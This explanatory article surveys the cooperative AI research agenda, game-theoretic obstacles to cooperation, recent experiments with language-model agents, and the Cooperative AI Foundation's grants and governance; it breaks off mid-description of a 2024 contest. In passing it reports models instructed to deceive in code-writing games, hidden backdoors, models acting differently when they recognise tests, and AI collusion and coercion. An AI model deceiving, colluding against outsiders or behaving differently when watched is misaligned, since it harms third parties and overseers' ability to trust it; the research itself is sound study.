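# Cooperative AI: the research agenda and the Cooperative AI Foundation

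## What is cooperative AI, and how does it differ from alignment?

Cooperative AI studies how artificial intelligence can help people, machines and organisations reach outcomes that benefit them all when their interests only partly agree. Eight researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of Waterloo named the field and set its agenda. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define it as AI research that tries to "help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They distinguish it from alignment, which aims to make an AI system do what the people who deploy it intend.

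One of their examples is a lane change. Car A needs to cross several lanes in busy traffic. Car B could make room, and would, as long as A keeps moving across and does not settle in B's lane. Suppose both cars drive themselves and come from different makers, so neither has inside knowledge of the other's software.

Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. In a *game*, each agent's result, or *payoff*, depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In the lane change, using made-up numbers, both cars score 0 if B holds its position. If B makes room and A moves on, both score 1, because traffic flows. If B makes room and A stays, A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5. Once A has the space, it does better by staying. B can foresee this, so it holds its position and both score 0. These choices form an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no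 agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer the outcome where each scores 1, but A cannot commit itself to moving on. The payoffs belong to the passengers, who are the cars' *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf AI agents act.

Games differ in how much the players' interests agree. Two drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on have purely common interests, because each cares only that they choose the same side. Chess is pure conflict, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. The lane change is one of the many *mixed-motive* games between these extremes, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

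### Which games AI researchers had studied

Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI research had put too much of its effort into the conflict end of this range. Its most famous multi-agent successes, in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all came in games where one side's win is the other's loss, and an agent trained on such a game has no opportunity to learn to cooperate. Researchers had a good reason to choose these games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, a computer can find it efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Mixed-motive games do not have these properties in general.

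Pure conflict is unusual among the smallest games, which have two players with two actions each and therefore four possible outcomes. If we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, and not the size of the payoffs, there are 24 possible rankings for each player and 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these pairs differ only in how the players' actions are labelled, and counting those as the same game leaves 144 distinct games. Only six are pure conflict, meaning that the two players' rankings are exact opposites. With three or more players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two players can usually gain by joining forces against a third.

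However, the count may not reflect how common pure conflict is in practice, because real encounters may not be spread evenly across the games in the catalogue. The bar for not being pure conflict is also low, since a game meets it if both players have the same worst outcome, as two drivers heading for a collision do. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but they did not measure this.

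They did measure citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game each one studied, then looked at which kinds of paper each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

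This is a rough proxy, as the paper acknowledges. Keywords can misclassify an article, and a researcher may cite a Go program for its learning method without any interest in Go. A gap this large is still decent evidence that machine learning leaned towards conflict more than neighbouring fields did, though at least 85% of those citations went elsewhere. The work on conflict was also useful for other problems. For example, the paper notes that counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research, later improved results in mixed-motive games. It also describes the field as already turning towards Hanabi, a card game that all the players win or lose together, and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances.

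### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish *vertical* from *horizontal* coordination. Alignment researchers work on vertical coordination, which means getting an agent to do what its principal wants when there is one clear principal whose wishes take priority over the machine's. Dafoe and colleagues see horizontal coordination as the core of cooperative AI. It means getting several principals, or their agents, to cooperate when the preferences of all of them count. If alignment succeeds completely, a person and their machine have a pure common interest, which makes them an edge case for a science of cooperation. Questions of bargaining, trust and commitment arise mostly when that pair deals with other people and their machines.

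This is why the agenda takes the agents' preferences as given. The lane change would be easy if car A's software gave equal weight to both cars' passengers, but A's passenger might not buy such a car. Allan Dafoe made this point in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, saying that a principal in a negotiation wants a faithful delegate rather than a nice one. He said the research program aims for cooperative skill, which is different from a generous disposition. Taking preferences as given also limits the subject. Once the agents and their preferences are specified, whether some other outcome would suit all of them better is a fairly definite question. The 2020 paper raises the concern that without such a limit the term would blur into "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

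The term has since been used a little more loosely. *What is Cooperative AI?* is an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that funds much of the field. It describes the aim as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all", which includes people outside the bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) keeps to the narrower sense and treats work on the preferences themselves, such as keeping spite out of AI systems, as a separate kind of intervention.

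Two agents can come into conflict even if each is perfectly aligned with the company it serves. For example, suppose companies A and B are in dispute over a market worth 100, and each has a faithful agent handle the matter. A trial would cost each side 10. B's legal case is either strong or weak, and only B's agent knows which. At trial, A would win 30 on average if B's case is strong and 70 if it is weak, and B would get the rest. After costs, a trial is worth 60 to B if its case is strong and 20 if it is weak.

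A's agent can offer B slightly more than 60, which B will accept whether its case is strong or weak, leaving A with almost 40. It can also offer slightly more than 20. B will accept that if its case is weak, leaving A with almost 80, but if its case is strong, B will refuse and A will get 20 at trial. If A's agent puts the chance of a strong case at one in four, the low offer is worth about 65 to A on average and the high offer about 40. So it makes the low offer, and one time in four the companies go to court and lose a combined 20 that a settlement would have saved, even though neither agent has disobeyed its principal or made a mistake. B's agent gains nothing by announcing that its case is strong, because an agent with a weak case would announce the same.

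Dafoe extends this point to states, arguing that great powers whose AI systems serve them perfectly could still drift into arms races and war, so alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe also suggests that alignment may not even be necessary. If humanity had solved only 90% of the alignment problem but could coordinate globally, it could agree to use AI systems only where they were safe. Dafoe calls this a strong claim. It assumes far more agreement among governments than they have ever reached, and more skilful AI negotiators would supply only part of it. The claim that alignment is insufficient does not depend on this assumption, as the example of the two companies shows.

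### Would capable agents cooperate anyway?

Rob Wiblin, interviewing Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, raised the obvious objection that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so any competent agent must learn it. On this view, companies also have commercial reasons to make sure it does, and a system as clever as a person ought to be able to reason its way out of pointless conflicts, as thoughtful people do. Dafoe calls the extreme version the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. On this hypothesis, the ability to cooperate grows along with general ability until advanced systems solve humanity's coordination problems as a by-product. If it is true, researchers can concentrate on alignment and leave cooperation to the AI systems.

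Dafoe agrees with much of this. Some cooperative skill will come by default, just as some safety will, and the aim of investing early is to develop that skill sooner relative to the power of the agents that need it. But Dafoe doubts the extreme version of the argument. People can read one another because they share a biology, much of a culture and a limited range of goals. AI systems may have stranger goals and may accept all-or-nothing gambles that most people would refuse. A bargainer has little reason to let its opponent inspect its neural network, and inspection could miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses how the system behaves.

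*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) gives a more systematic answer, building on political scientists' explanations of war between rational states. Rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative because they have private information, as in the court case, or because they cannot commit themselves, as in the lane change. They can also miscoordinate. The worrying case is when each side binds itself to a demand before knowing the other's, and the two demands are incompatible.

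Very capable AI systems might have remedies that people lack. Clifton suggests that they could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires, or could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But these remedies might come too late. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves, and one that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival that does not. Even if agents were perfectly honest and perfectly able to commit, they could still make incompatible demands, because at least one of them would have to commit without being sure what the other would do. Being better able to commit could also embolden agents to make more threats.

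Others doubt that people can hand the problem over to AI systems. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that doing so is unsafe and that the systems' developers are better placed to coordinate than the systems' more far-sighted successors, though even the developers might fail. The online essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that aligned agents would pursue their principals' quarrels faster than any human procedure could settle them, and that no agent could act as judge because not everyone concerned would accept it. Dafoe is more hopeful on this last point and imagines rival systems building a mediator that each can check for hidden bias.

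All of this shows that capable, aligned agents could fail to cooperate, but it gives little indication of how often they would. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes this and expects the real disagreement to be over quantities, such as how likely various conflicts are and how much work on conflict adds to work on alignment. Someone who expects trustworthy AI assistants to exist well before any dangerous bargain takes place can reasonably leave much of the research to those assistants.

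Dafoe and colleagues' warning about timing is harder to set aside on these grounds. Cooperation relies on vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols established earlier, and companies may unintentionally lock in poor ones as they deploy more AI systems. Greater intelligence would only partly solve this problem. A bad convention can be an equilibrium, so an agent that sees its faults still loses by abandoning it alone, just as a driver would by switching alone to the better side of the road. Clever agents could arrange to switch together, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that moving to a better equilibrium usually takes more mutual understanding than staying in the current one. The argument is plausible and applies to agents of any ability. Its importance depends on how hard the early conventions turn out to be to replace, which nobody knew in 2020.

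### Where the field came from

Computer scientists worked on these problems before the term "cooperative AI" existed. They simulated groups of interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the 1990s they turned to auctions, markets and automated negotiation. In 1997 Sarit Kraus urged them to study agents with mixed motives as well as those with common interests.

By 2020, concern about advanced AI had led several groups to similar questions. In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research could better take humanity's survival into account. Their report covers 29 research directions, according to a 30 May 2020 announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked. Critch told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the most likely source of existential risk was competition among many AI systems and their backers, with harmful side effects that no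 company has an incentive to prevent. Clifton led a research agenda on conflict and failed bargaining between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft of their paper in August 2019 and finished it in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The call for papers ranged from negotiating agents to trust, reputation and market design. The paper organizes the subject around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They knew that most of these topics already had researchers. But they describe a research field as "a bet about where productive conversations lie", and they bet that useful exchanges were failing to happen because researchers lacked a common goal, a shared theory and vocabulary, and deliberate contact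 with the other sciences of cooperation. No single test can settle such a bet, so it has to be judged by the work it leads to. They also wanted more attention to *social dilemmas*, the mixed-motive games in which each agent does better by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect.

In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. In the opening, which The Living Library reprints, they accuse AI research of "methodological individualism" and describe self-driving cars as novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. They also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in the comment. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, thought that the comment's goals would make the world better in expectation, and saw most room for improvement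 in AI that helps other agents, including people, to cooperate. Shah was less sure of the method they favoured, which was to train many agents together by reinforcement learning, and could imagine that fine-tuning a large language model to be cooperative using human judgements would work better.

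## What do agents need in order to cooperate, and can the same abilities do harm?

Dafoe and colleagues introduce their four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) through a series of two-player games. Each game has an obstacle that the capabilities introduced earlier cannot remove.

### Understanding and communication

In the *one-sided assurance game*, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem but mainly wants to work on the same one as Column. If both choose C, each scores 1. If both choose D, Row scores 1 and Column 0. If Row chooses D and Column chooses C, Row scores 0 and Column 0.5. If Row chooses C and Column chooses D, Row scores −0.1 and Column 0.

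If Row knows Column's preferences, it will expect Column to choose C and will choose C too. If Row has to guess, and puts the chance of Column choosing C below about 52%, it will prefer D. That leaves both worse off, because Column always chooses C. Row's ignorance is the only obstacle, and *understanding* removes it. Dafoe and colleagues use the word broadly, to mean that an agent's behaviour takes adequate account of what others will do, whether it reasons this out or has adapted to them through training or evolution.

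The other three games are symmetric, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe them. Cooperating means hunting stag in the Stag Hunt and swerving in Chicken.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

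In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Each hunter may know the other's preferences perfectly and still not know which equilibrium the other expects. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than about 55% likely to join in (1.2/2.2), so a cautious pair will hunt hare.

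*Communication* solves this. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the listener does best by hunting stag, which gives the speaker a reason to hunt stag too. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing. The speaker also has no reason to lie, since a hare hunter scores 0 whatever the other hunter does.

Talk is less useful in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. In each of the game's two predictable equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Talking may not prevent a crash, because a driver who secretly plans to swerve would also announce "I am going straight", so the other can disbelieve the announcement or pretend not to have heard it.

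### Commitment

A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has made a *commitment*. The other driver now scores 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so they swerve. A commitment device is anything that makes a promise or threat credible by removing options or changing the agent's incentives.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a commitment that depends on what the other player does. Each player does better by defecting, scoring 1.5 rather than 1 if the other cooperates and 0 rather than −0.5 if the other defects, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If Row makes a binding promise to cooperate whatever Column does, Column can score 1 by cooperating or 1.5 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets −0.5. But if Row can commit to cooperating *if and only if* Column does, Column scores 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column cooperates.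 In the lane change, an unconditional promise to keep moving would have been enough, had car A been able to make one, because only A was tempted to break the bargain.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish *unilateral* commitments, which one agent can make alone, from *multilateral* ones, such as legal contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent. The simplest unilateral commitment is a hard-to-reverse action, such as a large firm's investment in a technical standard. Unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to construct, because the agent must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour and be able to find out what the other agent does. One real attempt is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

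Software may make conditional commitments easier. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. The earliest cooperative programs cooperated only if the two programs matched exactly, according to the review in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will reciprocate.

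Language models can read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. They also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Copies told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not score much better than their opponents. Agents can therefore make conditional promises by showing their code, but a reader that misjudges about one program in eight cannot fully rely on those promises.

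### Institutions

Dafoe and colleagues use *institutions* to mean the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape how a group interacts. Some of these change the game itself, and the simplest change is to repeat it.

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to defect forever once the other has defected. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, for example because the game continues with probability δ. Permanent cooperation is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 1.5, followed by zero in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, or δ ≥ 1/3, even if the players have no contract or other way to bind themselves.

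But permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the players also need compatible expectations. They must be uncertain about when the game ends, too. If both know which round is the last, both will defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players who cannot follow this reasoning very far may keep cooperating, so better understanding sometimes makes cooperation harder.

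Other institutions serve a similar purpose in larger groups. Norms add informal rewards and punishments. Reputation systems, like eBay's ratings, give traders something to lose when they deal with strangers. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules under which self-interested agents do best by being honest. For instance, if the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. The political scientist James Fearon conjectures that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the cooperation problem.

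### Do these devices work for language models?

Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, calls for a comparative science of such devices in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Tewolde has in mind platforms where agents from many providers trade and negotiate. The platform's designer cannot choose the agents' goals but can choose the rules for how they interact.

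The first comparison, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, play four social dilemmas against one another. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the better-scoring models become more common.

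| Device | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The agents keep the same partners for an uncertain number of rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change each round, and agents see their new partners' recent games | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | Agents also see the games of their partners' past partners, and so on | 0.23 | not calculated |
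| Mediation | A third party acts for all who delegate to it, under a plan they know in advance | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents agree to binding payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, there should be no differences between the devices. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each type of device can make that outcome an equilibrium, though devices that rely on repeated play need a long enough expected future. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half, and they set it at 80%. However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every device, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium the models will reach.

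When the models could see their partners' records, they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in that round than with partners that had no record yet. Tewolde suspects that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation. A contract states how the incentives have changed, whereas a record needs interpretation, and results were worse with the longer record. But the team tried only one or two versions of each device and gave the models no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records, so the ranking could change with better designs.

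The scores after selection are also higher than they would be in a market where weaker agents stay in use. With contracts and equal numbers of each model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The simulation reaches nearly perfect cooperation partly by shrinking the share of models like GPT-4o, but people may keep using a weak agent because it is cheap or familiar.

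In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts in a more complex game. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, 32% of the promised payments failed, including cases where a player had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

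The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. When software enforced the contract, the pair's average score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. That rate fell to 46% when the contract was left in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during the game. The written terms were about as generous, but they usually covered only part of the route, and the models became complacent, treating the terms as a reason not to make the further trades they needed.

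An agent may also cooperate because it believes that its partner reasons as it does and will therefore make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a test in which nine models received a score for how similar they were to their partner. The score's effect on cooperation varied drastically between models, and cooperation became very difficult with more than two players. Tewolde, who describes the same line of work, adds that the models reacted to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Anyone able to forge the score could exploit this.

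These experiments show that the rules of an encounter can change what current models do, even when each model pursues only its own points. They are weaker evidence of how AI agents will behave in real markets. Cecilia Tilli of the Foundation argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that models have probably met the classic games in training, respond strongly to irrelevant details of wording, and may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors. Agents trained to do so might find better contracts, but they might also find better ways to get around them.

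### How cooperative abilities can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section of their agenda to the objection that cooperative skills are dual-use. They divide it into three parts.

Cooperation can hurt people outside the group. Criminals use reputation systems on the dark web, bidders rig auctions, and a more united country may be a greater danger to its neighbours. Societies forbid many kinds of cooperation for this reason, from price-fixing to sharing answers in an exam. In the Traveler's Dilemma, one of the CoopEval games, each player names a price between $2 and $5, and the players score as cooperative if both name $5 instead of undercutting each other, though two shops that did this would be running a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion, and Tewolde wants future tests to record whom cooperation harms as well as whom it benefits.

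The same skills also help with coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that has learned to send believable messages can tell believable lies. An agent that can commit can make credible threats as well as credible promises. In Chicken, the driver who throws away the steering wheel scores 1.5 and leaves the other with 0.5. A milder example comes from the contract experiment, on boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points more than it gave up, in contracts where each player could promise at most 20 points.

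Cooperation often depends on coercion and rivalry, so researchers cannot simply remove them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of retaliation keeps players cooperating. The enforced contracts of Wyse and colleagues reduced a player's score to zero if it could not deliver a promised chip. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups has been one of the main forces teaching people to cooperate within them. Training AI agents through similar competition might produce good team members that are also skilled at fighting other teams.

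### Is broad cooperative competence beneficial?

Dafoe and colleagues propose the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which holds that large increases in cooperative skill usually improve welfare overall if many agents share in them. They offer three arguments for it but present it as a baseline for research, not an established result.

They argue first that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. They find it plausible that the direct benefits will often be larger if skill at cooperating is widespread. But an indirect effect can easily be larger. When competing shops form a cartel, their customers typically lose more than the shops gain, since some pay more and others go without. The argument therefore depends on the skill being widespread, so that customers can organise too. Even equal skill may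 not be enough, because a few shops can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of customers can. AI agents might eventually make large groups easier to organise, but the similarity experiment, in which models had trouble with more than two players, gives no sign of it yet.

They next argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They concede that this argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence, and note that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them treat one another more cautiously.

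Chicken is a counterexample, because the drivers' equal skills can hurt them both instead of cancelling out. If both become better at committing themselves, and each throws away the steering wheel before seeing the other do it, they crash and score 0. The nuclear record is also short, and it includes the Cuban Missile Crisis, which Dafoe and colleagues themselves describe as a near catastrophe, made worse by diplomatic messages that could take more than 12 hours to process. Skills also cancel out only if both sides improve together, and the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o under contracts suggests that agents on the same platform may differ a great deal.

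The last argument is historical. Single cells joined into organisms, and tribes into cities, states and a global economy, so larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. This is good evidence that cooperation helps groups survive and grow, but weaker evidence that it improves welfare, since a large empire can outcompete its neighbours while making most of its subjects miserable. If competition between groups drove these transitions, as Dafoe and colleagues believe, the losers' suffering should also be counted.

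The hypothesis is still a reasonable starting point. Trade, law and science all depend on cooperative skill, and few people would want less of it. But each argument depends on who gains the skill and how quickly. The first AI agents with strong bargaining skills may well belong to whoever can pay for them.

### Differential progress

In a 2022 seminar for the Foundation, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use. They called this *differential progress* on cooperative intelligence. In the online post *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a Foundation employee concedes that deception, manipulation and extortion need the same capabilities as cooperation, but argues that others are developing these capabilities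 anyway, so the field should study them and try to steer them. This is a fair reason to study the capabilities, but it doesn't justify work that makes agents better at threats sooner than they would otherwise have been.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest several abilities that may favour cooperation. One is cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't lower the sender's payoff. It may help because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good, but this option protects only agents that notice when they are being misled. Other candidates are trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

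They also suggest that multilateral commitments may be safer than unilateral ones. Requiring consent rules out the simplest threats, as no driver would sign a contract to swerve in return for nothing. But it does not protect people who are not asked to sign, such as the customers of a cartel. It also does not guarantee a fair bargain between those who do sign, as the take-it-or-leave-it offers show. Researchers on *safe Pareto improvements* look for restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off, though much still depends on who counts as a party.

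Sorting abilities into safe and dangerous ones may not be possible in general. Tilli lists more than two dozen properties of agents that could affect cooperation, including credibility, persuasiveness, coerciveness and a tendency to punish those who break norms. Tilli does not say which are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. Credibility, for example, is welcome when an agent makes fair offers but dangerous when it makes threats. In its funding priorities (*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*), the Foundation therefore separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and invites research on whether and how far differential progress is possible.

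## What does the Cooperative AI Foundation fund, and what has the work found?

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that pays for research on cooperative AI and does some of its own. It was founded in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a single donor, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The donor began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the wiki page *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

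The charity still depends on this donor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) shows an income of £2.37 million, nearly all of it from a $3.0 million payment by Macroscopic Ventures. That payment was one year's share of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment. When the Foundation advertised for its first chief executive (*Chief Executive Officer*, 2026), it included finding a wider range of funders among the duties. It also warned that its research priorities, and even its understanding of what cooperative AI means, might have to change because AI had advanced faster than expected. The trustees chose Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

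The Cooperative AI Foundation, which aims to make AI more cooperative for everyone's benefit, judges possible projects by their importance (whether the work would make a real difference to advanced AI systems), neglectedness (whether someone else would do it anyway) and tractability (whether researchers are likely to make progress). It looks for improvements over the next 10–20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support.

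### Who oversees the money

The Foundation's trustees include three people who work for companies that build AI: Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The chair is Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jesse Clifton, another trustee, is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic Ventures has invested in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The Foundation's advisers include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and three advisers (Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques) have led projects that the Foundation funded.

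Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge a proposal often know the applicant. But they give AI companies and the main donor some influence over which risks get studied. The Foundation has safeguards. A committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations on grant applications, and the trustees make the final decision on any grant above £50,000. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, also lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. It gives only the policy's title, so it doesn't show whether a trustee must leave the room when a colleague's application is discussed.

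### Where the money went

The Foundation made no grants to institutions in 2022, then gave them £1.80 million in 2023 and £750,100 in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The grants below come from the Foundation's lists from December 2024 and July 2025.

| Subject | Recipient | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |
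| Machine learning among many agents | Jakob Foerster's lab, University of Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 |
| Cooperation and negotiation in language models | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Norms for sustainable cooperation | Max Kleiman-Weiner, University of Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 |
| Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor (about $65,000) | 2025–2026 |
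| How models acquire goals such as spite | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 |

The early grants mainly built up research groups. FOCAL works on the decision theory and game theory that advanced agents would need to cooperate. Macroscopic Ventures separately committed $3 million to FOCAL, six times the Foundation's grant. The Oxford grant paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in Foerster's lab, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The lab studies agents that account for how others learn and sometimes influence that learning.

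Hatz's and Taylor's projects directly address the worry that cooperative skills are dual-use. Hatz is developing ways to measure coercive abilities. Taylor is testing, for example, whether a model that has seen more spiteful behaviour is more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning. These are among the Foundation's smaller grants, and they came three years after its seminar series included the case for differential progress. The larger language-model project is also relevant, because Jaques and Levine set out to measure deception as well as negotiation.

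In 2024 the Foundation received just over 350 grant applications and funded three, totaling £657,000. It ended the year with reserves of £2.72 million, about 18 times the minimum it aims to hold. It therefore seems to have had enough money but too few proposals it wanted to fund. For 2025 it described more precisely what it was looking for and asked only the best applicants for a full proposal.

The Foundation also supports doctoral students. It chose 16 fellows for 2025 and gave eight of them its full funding package. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 more, including one who will look inside AI models for the circuits that let them coordinate in secret. The highest-ranked 2026 fellows could receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses. The Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers no living or tuition stipends, only smaller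 budgets such as $7,000 a year for conferences and computing. Its selection criteria include whether the research might have harmful consequences.

### Cooperating with strangers

An agent may cooperate well only because it has practised with the same partners. The Foundation has therefore backed two contests at NeurIPS in which agents had to deal with unfamiliar partners. The first, in 2023, used Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT ran it with a grant of $134,175, using new mixed-motive scenarios that tested abilities such as coordination, bargaining and enforcement. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

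The second contest, in 2024, was for LLM agents, which are large language models set up to act by themselves. It used Concordia, a framework in which a "game master" reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The 197 participants made 878 submissions.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team could not win by using a stronger one. The 25 teams that submitted agents supplied only the surrounding code, which could give the model a memory, do calculations or change how the situation was presented to the model.

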